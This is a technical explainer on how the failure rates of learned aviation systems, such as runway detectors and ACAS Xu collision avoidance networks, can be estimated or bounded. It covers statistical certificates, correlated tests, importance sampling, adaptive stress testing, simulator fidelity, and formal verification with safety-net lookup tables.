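In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate meant to meet aviation's strictest target. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The developer then takes images the model classifies correctly, such as photos of pedestrians, and makes many randomly disturbed copies of each. For every copy, the method records the highest score the model gives to a wrong answer.

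If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, the method fits a normal curve to them and uses it to calculate the probability that the model would choose a wrong answer. It then averages this probability over the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. The fitted curve is useful because it can give a tiny probability even if none of the copies failed.

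The fit's weak point is its reliance on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve, while 1,000 copies will rarely contain anything much beyond three. If one copy in a million fails for an unusual reason, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss these failures, even though the true failure rate is 1,000 times the limit.

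The evidence for the method's accuracy comes from much coarser measurements. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of exact calculations for small collision avoidance networks of 300 neurons. In a test on text with typing errors, where the scores did not follow a normal distribution, it estimated 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for everyday purposes but 1.7 million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

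Another problem is that the method starts only from correctly classified images, so it measures only how stable correct answers are. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten under perfect conditions would get a perfect score if its correct answers never changed when the image was disturbed. Developers would have to measure the original misses separately.

The paper's worked example is an emergency braking system for cars with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. The paper compares this hourly limit directly with a failure probability per disturbed image, though a camera may deliver tens of thousands of images an hour. It gives neither a sample size nor a measured result. Levy and Perl point out that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to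 process at a million images a second.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several of these limits. Their guarantee fails if the scores are not normal, random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and a material change in operating conditions invalidates the certificate. They sensibly propose that regulators publish an acceptable failure rate before testing starts, and this proposal does not depend on their method. However, the certificate is unconvincing as evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁹. It could be more useful for finding conditions in which a model's answers are unstable.

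### Why 100,000 images can be worth 1,000

All the sample sizes so far count independent trials, and images from one approach to a runway are not independent. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much they are worth. If testers record m images on each of k approaches, and ρ is the correlation between misses on the same approach, then

effective number of images = k × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

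Misses are unrelated at ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 all images from an approach succeed or fail together. With 500 approaches, 200 images per approach and ρ = 0.5, the 100,000 images give about as much information as 100,000 ÷ 100.5, or about 1,000, independent images. If the measured miss rate is 10%, the uncertainty is about 1.9 percentage points either way, compared with the 0.2 points a tester would report by treating every image as independent.

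Flying twice as many approaches would double the effective number of trials, but a faster camera would not help, because even with 400 images per approach the number is still about 1,000. When counting lost runways rather than missed images, the 500 approaches count as at most 500 trials. If the detector found the runway every time, the upper bound on the rate of lost runways would be 3/500, or 0.6%.

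Approaches may not be independent of each other either. Suppose an aircraft passes the same 50 signs at its home airport 300 times each, and its detector never misses one. That makes 15,000 encounters, but if a sign's appearance matters more than the light or the weather, the test has effectively sampled only 50 signs. The detector could still miss almost 6% of signs elsewhere every time it encounters them.

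Conservative Bayesian inference does not have to assume that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives worst-case bounds for an assessor who is only partly confident that they are. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the prior evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence. A very long series of successes may mean that the system is excellent, or that the runs closely resemble one another and the system is not quite good enough. A sufficiently cautious assessor will favour the second explanation. More runs of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, so testers need to vary the airports, seasons and light, or find better prior evidence.

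### When the labels are wrong

A test cannot reliably measure errors that are rarer than the mistakes in its own labels. A detector exactly at the limit would miss about three of 15,000 signs. If one label in 1,000 marks a sign that isn't there, the test will show about 15 extra misses, and a good detector will seem to fail.

Testers can deal with those mistakes by rechecking every apparent loss. Signs that annotators overlook are a worse problem because they leave testers nothing to recheck. Suppose annotators overlook one sign in 1,000, mostly faded ones, and the detector loses half of those signs. It then loses at least one sign in 2,000, two and a half times the limit, but none of these losses appear in the results. A larger test with the same annotators would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Testers could instead take the sign positions from the airport's own survey, which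 does not depend on whether anyone can see the sign in the image.

Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests practical, so doubts about the test oracle, the tool or person that decides whether an output is correct, had become more important. If there is a 2% chance that the scoring software overlooks a whole class of failures, then without other evidence, even a trillion successful trials cannot justify more than about 98% confidence that the detector is free of such failures.

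It may also be impossible to determine the right answer from the recording. If the crew stops because of a warning, nobody sees whether the aircraft would otherwise have entered the closed area. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts of automated driving reconstruct what would have happened without an intervention, and they warn that the reconstruction depends on a model. For their own bounds, they assume that the labels are right, and they leave uncertain labels as an open challenge.

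### A new airport, season or model

A count of failure-free trials applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose 150 of the 15,000 signs were in snow and the detector found them all. The bound for snow alone is then 3/150, or 2%. If the airline moves the aircraft to an airport where a fifth of operations take place in snow, the old test cannot rule out a loss rate of 0.4% from snow alone, which is 20 times the limit.

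Old evidence is still useful if the new conditions are probably easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to the example of an automated car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the failure probability in each season is at most 10⁻⁴ per scenario, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the summer failure probability is at most 10⁻³.

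After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace an estimated 120 summer ones, a ratio of about eight to one. Further winter driving adds little, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

These confidence figures may be somewhat too high. With 200 summer scenarios and none from winter, a prior that puts 80% of its weight at 10⁻⁴ and 20% just above 10⁻³ can satisfy all the stated beliefs, yet it gives a confidence of about 83%, below the supposed worst case. The example also assumes a favourable change of season. An assessor moving from summer to winter could hardly be 90% sure that the new season is no worse.

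Retraining is a more drastic change because it can alter the score of any image. Strictly, the new model starts with no failure-free trials. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list retraining among the changes that put old evidence in doubt, but their method covers only a fixed system, and they leave changes to it for future work. Earlier work on improved systems reuses the old evidence by assuming that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. For a retrained detector, that assumption would itself need evidence, since better results in snow do not rule out a new weakness in rain.

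Developers can test a new model on the old recordings instead of flying all the encounters again, because the camera images don't depend on which model processes them. This works only if they haven't used those recordings to improve the model. If they retrain the detector until it reports a sign it missed in the test set, its success on that sign is no evidence that it will detect others.

Passing a test becomes weaker evidence when developers try many versions of a model on the same recordings, even if they never train on them. Suppose they test 20 retrained versions on the same 15,000 signs, and every version has an error rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of losing no signs and passing, so if their losses were unrelated, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Developers should therefore choose a version using one set of recordings and test it on another set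 kept aside for that purpose.

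## Can a deliberate search for failures in simulation replace random trials?

A deliberate search can replace random trials when the aim is to find failures. It can also greatly reduce the number of simulated runs that testers need to estimate how often failures occur. But it cannot show that the simulator is accurate, so testers still need real flights.

Finding failures and estimating their frequency are easy to confuse, because both can involve making a model fail on purpose. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A team that searches for failures and finds 50 simulated landings in which a detector misses the runway learns that the detector can fail, and perhaps why, but not whether it will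 fail once in 100 landings or once in 100 million.

### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Plain simulation, or Monte Carlo simulation, draws situations as often as they occur in service and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is r, the standard error of the estimate after n runs, as a share of r, is

√((1 − r) ÷ (n × r))

To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10%, testers need about 10⁸ runs, which produce only about 100 failures. At one second per run, this takes about three years.

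Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than nature does and then corrects for it. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in service and q(x) its probability in the test, and let f(x) be 1 if the model fails in that situation and 0 if it does not. Then

P(failure) = Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x)

The estimate from n runs is therefore the sum of the weights p(x) ÷ q(x) over the failed runs, divided by n. The weight is small for situations that are much more common in the test than in real flight.

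Suppose fresh snow and a low sun coincide in one landing in 10,000, and a detector misses the runway in 1% of those landings and in no others. Its true miss rate is then 10⁻⁶. Testers simulate 10,000 landings, half of them with snow and a low sun, and see about 50 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of about 14%. In 10,000 random landings, they would probably have seen no misses.

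Testers who know which snowy landings are worst can do better. In an ideal scheme where one run in ten fails and every failure has the same weight, about 900 runs are enough for a 10% error. A perfect scheme would draw only failures, and a single run would give the exact answer. But testers could build that scheme only if they already knew the failure probability they are trying to estimate, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) points out.

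Moss and colleagues tested a neural runway detector on images from the X-Plane flight simulator, varying the glide slope and the distance to the runway. Because each simulated image takes time, their method fits a fast statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail. It then tests new combinations of slope and distance where the prediction is least certain, along the edge of the predicted failure region, and in the most likely part of that region. It calculates the failure probability from the fitted model. On an artificial problem with a similar failure region, plain simulation produced no estimate in 252,500 runs. In 2023 the team was using the method to supplement the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

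### A confident answer that is far too low

Importance sampling can greatly underestimate the miss rate if the detector has a weakness that the testers do not suspect. Suppose the detector in the snow example also misses 1% of runways when wet asphalt reflects the sun, which happens in one landing in 1,000. The true miss rate is now 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. If half the test runs are snowy and the other half are ordinary landings, only about five of the 10,000 runs will include wet glare, and the detector has a 95% chance of missing none of those runways. The testers will then report a rate of about 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 14%, when the true rate is 11 times that.

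The testers cannot detect this from the standard error because they calculate it only from the failures they saw. In the remaining 5% of cases, a miss in wet glare appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 18 times too high. The method is correct on average, but most teams using it would get a figure that is far too low. If every run were snowy, no number of runs would reveal the second weakness.

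*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports that several separate kinds of failure are common in aerospace. Much recent work therefore aims to cover more of them. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) combines many simple distributions, while *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) searches a transformed version of the input space. Both papers test their methods on a simulated system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

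In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) always draw a fixed share of runs from ordinary operation, as in the snow example, which keeps every weight below a known maximum. This lets them derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds even if the search overlooked a failure region. DNV, the assurance company that took part in the research, describes the procedure as "find, target, certify" in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

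The guarantee requires many runs when failures are very rare. At 95% confidence, the bound is at least about 8.6 times the maximum weight divided by the number of runs. For the 10,000 runs in the snow example, the minimum is 0.17%, while 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure would give a bound of 0.03%. A higher bound makes sense because only the ordinary runs protect against a weakness that nobody suspected. The method is more useful when failures are common enough for ordinary runs to find many of them. In a simulation of a car braking behind another, Dietrich and colleagues' bound approached the true failure probability much faster than the usual bound from ordinary runs.

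### Searching for the most likely collision

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system then being developed to replace the existing one, TCAS. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Although ACAS X is not an image detector, developers could use the same search on a learned model, because it needs no knowledge of how the system works inside.

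The search program controls what the pilots do when they are not following an instruction from ACAS X. Each simulated encounter lasts up to 50 steps of one second. At every step, the program receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it chose. The program receives a bonus if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to their closest distance, which steers it towards near collisions before it has found one. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in a near collision. The program simulates each two-aircraft starting situation 2,000 times, returning more often to manoeuvres that earned high rewards.

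Lee and colleagues took the two-aircraft situations from a statistical model of US radar data. In the three-aircraft situations, all the aircraft headed for the same point. They also searched for encounters that one system handled safely and the other did not:

| Search | Starting situations | Situations with a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
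| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 22 |

When Lee and colleagues gave plain simulation the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, it found no near collisions.

Some of the failures revealed flaws in the system's rules. In several two-aircraft encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and then the same instruction, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred aggressively against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do.

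In 18 of the 100 situations, the program found at least one path to a near collision, however improbable, so the result is not a failure rate of 18%. In about six million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, against 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for TCAS. The likelihoods that the search assigns to its paths are not failure rates either. One path's value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ is a probability density, which depends on the units and the number of random choices, so it can't be compared with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

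If the search finds no failures, the situation may be safe or the search may have been too short. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches also tend to settle on a single failure and leave others unexplored, so developers should search again after each repair. The comparison between two systems could be especially useful for retrained detectors, because it looks directly for cases that the old version handled and the new one does not.

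### How to make a runway image

To search for failures of a runway detector, testers need a program that can produce an image of any approach. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides one that uses Google Earth, along with a dataset of mostly synthetic images and some hand-labelled frames from real landings. Bougacha and colleagues extended the program for LARD 2.0.

The generator writes a file listing the aircraft's position and orientation, the runway, and the date and time. A virtual globe or flight simulator then renders what a camera would see from there. Because the positions of the camera and the runway corners are known, the program can calculate where the corners fall in the image and label them automatically.

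Bougacha and colleagues corrected the corner coordinates for each image source. They placed a virtual camera directly above each end of every runway and trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the painted stripes there. They then calculated the corners' latitude and longitude from the position of the stripes in each image.

The generator drew the aircraft's position and angles evenly across the permitted ranges. This gives good coverage, but most real approaches stay close to the centre line, so a plain miss rate on these images would give unusual approaches too much weight. Testers could correct this with importance sampling, since they know how the generator drew the positions. They could use ADS-B, the position reports that aircraft broadcast, to estimate how often real aircraft fly each kind of approach. The generator can also render recorded ADS-B tracks directly.

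### When simulated and real tests disagree

Even with the right positions, a detector may respond differently to a synthetic image and a photograph. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes this gap to differences in the appearance of objects, the environment, the sensor, the background and the composition of the scene. Chigot and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by penalising their runway detector during training for representing synthetic and real runways differently. This raised average precision by less than one point over training on a mix of the two kinds of image, both by day and at night.

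Synthetic images that are useful for training may still make a poor test. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared tests on real and synthetic images for drone cameras. In one comparison, four models were tested on detecting road debris in 76 real images and in 200 real scenes altered by an AI image generator. All four scored lower overall on the synthetic images, mostly because of false alarms, but their ranking stayed the same. The best model found about 61% of the debris in both sets, while the worst raised about ten false alarms per synthetic image and two per real one.

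In the other comparison, four detectors looked for pedestrians and vehicles, and all of them did better on the synthetic images:

| Detector | Average precision, real images | Average precision, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

The best detector on real images was the worst on synthetic ones. The scores on real images are close together, and Zhi and colleagues give no margins of error for them, so that ranking may be partly chance. The two sets also show different scenes, so it is hard to attribute the discrepancy to the image generator alone. Still, a developer who looked only at the synthetic scores would greatly overestimate how well all four detectors did on the real images.

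Zhi and colleagues also found too few small objects in synthetic images of five kinds of scene. By their definition, a quarter of the objects in the real images were small, compared with about 1% or fewer in three of the synthetic sets. This would be a serious flaw in aviation, where a detector has to find a distant aircraft or runway early, while it is still small in the image.

Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulator is suitable for testing. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for approaches in very poor visibility and compared 404 of its images with 469 real ones. An image passed if, for example, a simulated coastal airport looked more like real coastal airports than like at least two of the three other types. Between 90.1% and 94.8% passed, but random guessing would pass about half. The test also does not show whether a detector would miss the same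 runways in both sets. Zhu and colleagues state that their 90% criterion is not a safety threshold and that simulation does not replace validation with real flights. They had to take many of their real images from YouTube, often without knowing the camera or the aircraft's exact position.

### Checking the simulator against real flights

A small error in the assumed traffic can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Moss and colleagues assumed that glide slopes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Under that assumption, a detector that failed on every approach steeper than 5 degrees would fail about once in 32,000 approaches. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, it would fail about once in 2,300. Moss and colleagues note that testers could learn these distributions from past flights. This would be fairly easy for glide slopes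 because aircraft routinely record their positions, but records of glare on wet runways are probably much harder to find.

Simplifying a simulation can make a system look safer or less safe than it is. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft perfect sensors, which probably made ACAS X look safer. But they also left out the early traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were more likely in the simulator than in reality.

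To check the simulator's images, testers can recreate a recorded flight with the same position, time and weather, then compare which runways the detector misses in the recorded and simulated versions. If the results differ, they can adjust the simulator's settings, but this fails when the simulator lacks a real effect. For example, changing the haze setting will not reproduce raindrops on the lens. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2026), a robotics paper, therefore estimates the settings together with a separate correction for what the simulator leaves out.

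Such comparisons cannot confirm very low failure rates. Suppose the detector finds the runway in 300 recorded approaches and in all their simulated copies. By the zero-failure bound, the recorded and simulated results could still disagree in up to 1% of approaches. If the miss rate in simulation is 10⁻⁶, the real rate could be 10,000 times higher.

Real flights can be more informative if testers fly them in a condition the search has found to be dangerous. If the detector finds the runway in 300 independent real approaches with fresh snow and a low sun, its miss rate in that condition is below 1% with 95% confidence. Since only one landing in 10,000 has that combination, misses there add less than 10⁻⁶ to the overall miss rate. It would take about three million randomly chosen landings to show an overall rate that low. However, the 300 flights provide no evidence about wet glare, or about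 any condition that neither the testers nor the simulator included.

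## When can wrong outputs be ruled out by proof or exhaustive checking?

Engineers can rule out wrong outputs if they know the right answer for every possible input and can check the model against each one. Collision avoidance nearly meets these conditions, because its inputs are a few numbers and a table already lists the best advice for each combination. Engineers can't check a runway detector this way, because nobody has written down which arrangements of pixels show a runway.

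### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that Lee and colleagues stress-tested, takes its advice from a table that its developers calculated in advance. They divided distances, angles and speeds into steps and modeled uncertain encounters as a Markov decision process to score every possible piece of advice for each combination. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best score.

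The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict". According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), the system uses five tables, one for each possible previous advice, and each covers nearly 90 million situations.

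These tables are too large for the computers on present aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory requirement at 4 GiB or more, while recent flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB. The tables are already a coarser version of the original calculation, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

A neural network can approximate the table in far less space. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes one that needs 2.4 MB. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it had fewer near collisions than the table but took 50 times as long to run. To reduce the running time, developers later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones.

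But the networks do not always give the table's advice. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's advice was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it was a turn. Average agreement obscures this difference because most situations need no turn. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one, and the comparison does not distinguish these from turns towards the other aircraft. However, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks' advice together with the resulting movement of the aircraft, and found the networks unsafe.

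### How a proof covers a whole region

Testing checks individual inputs, while formal verification covers every input in a region. The engineer specifies the region, such as all intruders within a certain distance straight ahead, and a property that the output must have there. A program then looks for an input in the region whose output violates the property. It may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time before doing either.

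Such proofs are possible because many networks consist of very simple steps. A typical node adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. Take a tiny network with one input x, two nodes and an output y:

a = max(0, x)  b = max(0, −x)  y = a + b

Suppose y must not exceed 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Both a and b can reach 1, so a quick estimate shows only that y is at most 2. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is zero and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases together prove the limit for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

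Every node can double the number of cases, so the ACAS Xu networks, with 300 nodes each, could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The program it describes, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the cases by splitting on a node, which means considering its two cases separately, only when necessary. After splitting on about 10% of the nodes, it could often settle the rest without further splits. Earlier specialised programs had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes.

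Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on the early ACAS Xu networks:

| Property | Required behaviour | Networks | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2 | Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Held on all |
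| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in one region each | 1 each | Held |

The developers decided that the failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Checking property 8 revealed a real error, in which the network contradicted the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The proofs were slow, taking about 110 hours for property 1 on the 41 networks where it held and 50 hours for property 6 on a single network.

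### What verification programs can do now

Verification programs have improved greatly since then. An annual competition, which drew eight teams in 2025, compares them on standard problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The problems included the ten ACAS Xu properties, the first four of which were checked on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. Three programs resolved every case within the limit of 116 seconds per case, and resolved many in a few seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

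The programs can also handle some much larger networks. The best one answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. On 60 questions about smaller image classifiers, chosen partly because they were hard, the same program answered only 63%.

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has errors. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The overall winner did so once and the fourth-placed program 94 times. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable, because the proof may assume exact arithmetic while the computer on the aircraft rounds every result. Katz and colleagues kept rounding errors small but could not guarantee that these errors never affected an answer. Ladner and colleagues hope that programs will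 eventually have to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, it seems sensible to confirm an important result with a second program that uses a different method.

Even proving ten properties leaves most of the table unchecked. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a turn in the wrong direction in a situation they don't cover.

### Checking every entry and storing the errors

In the "safety net" design, developers train the network on every entry in the table. Overfitting does no harm here because the network only has to reproduce a known table. The developers then run the network on every entry and store the correct advice for each one it gets wrong. In flight, the software checks this store first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. A less accurate network therefore makes the store larger without making the advice wrong.

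Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified public versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They tried networks of many shapes and got the smallest stores with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes each. The networks they chose reproduced at least 97% of the entries:

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
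| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both would fit in 512 MB. On an ordinary desktop processor, computing each piece of advice took less than a tenth of a millisecond, while ACAS X needs a new one about once a second. For the vertical system, the 2% of entries that the networks get wrong take up nearly all the memory.

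Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X table needs, and report that their horizontal system is almost 1,000 times smaller and their vertical one nearly 20 times smaller. This comparison overstates the savings, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the real systems. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. A plain list with one byte of advice for each entry would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the errors more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list.

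Christensen and colleagues estimate that at full scale, each part of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion entries instead of 53,792. A plain list would then no longer fit in 512 MB, even at one byte per entry. They acknowledge that a safety net for the real system would be considerably larger than theirs, and their results don't show whether it would fit.

Boniol and colleagues compress the ACAS Xu tables without a network. They turn each table into a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the situation, with identical branches stored only once. Each of the five tables shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and the diagrams give exactly the same advice for every entry. Since there are no network errors to correct, this looks like the better solution for these tables. Its main drawback is that it discards the scores, which ACAS Xu needs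 to avoid several aircraft at once. The networks that Christensen and colleagues chose also learn only the best advice, so their design probably has the same drawback.

### What happens between the entries

An intruder will rarely be at exactly one of the distances and angles in the table. A network that gives the right advice at 40,000 feet and at 48,000 feet could still give wrong advice at 44,000 feet, because checking the two ends doesn't test the values between them.

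Christensen and colleagues avoid this by rounding every situation to the nearest entry before consulting either the store or the network, so the network only receives values they have checked. However, advice that is right for the nearest entry may be wrong for the aircraft's actual situation. In HCAS, the entries for the intruder's bearing are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of nearly a kilometre.

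The guarantee of 100% correct advice therefore applies only to the entries. Christensen and colleagues state this limit and leave the values in between to future work. They say the original system blends the scores of neighbouring entries, while Boniol and colleagues say it uses the nearest entry. If the original system blends scores, the safety net's advice can differ from it between entries, even though the two agree at every entry.

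Damour and colleagues published an earlier safety net in 2021 that covered the values between table entries. They divided the possible situations into 304,000 boxes, with table entries at the boundaries. For each box, they used verification programs, including Reluplex, to try to prove that all the advice the network could give inside the box was consistent with the table. If the proof failed, the box went into the store. This guarantee is stronger, but it covers only fixed speeds and aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. Someone also has to decide what counts as consistent when the table gives different advice at different corners of a box.

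### Why runway detectors have no such table

Checking every possible image is infeasible. Even a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10²⁴⁶⁶ forms. A proof does not have to try each one, but it faces a bigger obstacle, which is that it needs a precise statement of what the detector should do. Engineers use learned models largely because they cannot define "this image contains a runway" in terms of pixels. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that formal analysis therefore does not apply directly to behaviour learned from data.

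Proofs for vision models usually start from an image with a known answer. They show that the model's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, often one or two brightness levels out of 255. This rules out some errors from slight sensor noise, but not errors from snow, glare or a runway at another airport, which can change thousands of pixels by far more.

One problem in the 2026 competition comes close to ruling out missed detections. Programs try to prove that a simplified object detector will still report a known object after any small change to an image of 52 by 52 pixels. The best program proved this in 66 of 72 cases. Results were much worse for three networks that recognize road signs. No program proved any of the 45 cases, and the best program found a change that altered the answer in 36 of them.

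Work on runways is at a similar stage. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) trains a network to decide whether an image shows a runway, using images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels so that verification programs can handle them. It leaves out images in which the runway covers 1 to 25 pixels, to separate the two classes more clearly, although small runways are probably among the hardest to detect. The proofs start only from images that the network already classifies correctly, so, like Levy and Perl's certificate, they cannot reveal a runway that the network misses in the original image.

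Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to resist small changes in everyday photographs. One that had to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels classified 84% of its test images correctly, and the proofs covered 66%. A similar network that had to withstand 8 levels classified 57% correctly, and the proofs covered 35%. An aircraft maker would be unlikely to accept so many ordinary errors in return for protection against small changes.

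Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. In one of the competition's problems, this network generates views of a taxiway from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A controller then steers by these images. Because the combined network has so few inputs, programs can prove properties for a whole range of positions, and nine programs answered all 60 questions. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, and testing in a simulator has the same weakness.

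Some useful properties can be checked without a complete list of right answers. The aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. The properties to be checked require, for example, that the estimate stay within an expected range for certain sensor readings. Seven programs answered all 62 questions about whether such properties hold, and 17 of the properties were false. Such proofs can rule out absurd predictions, but an estimate within the permitted range can still be too high.

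### When the table or its input is wrong

A network that exactly reproduces a table also reproduces the table's mistakes. For example, the stress tests of ACAS X found near collisions caused by the system's own rules, and an exact copy of those rules would cause them too.

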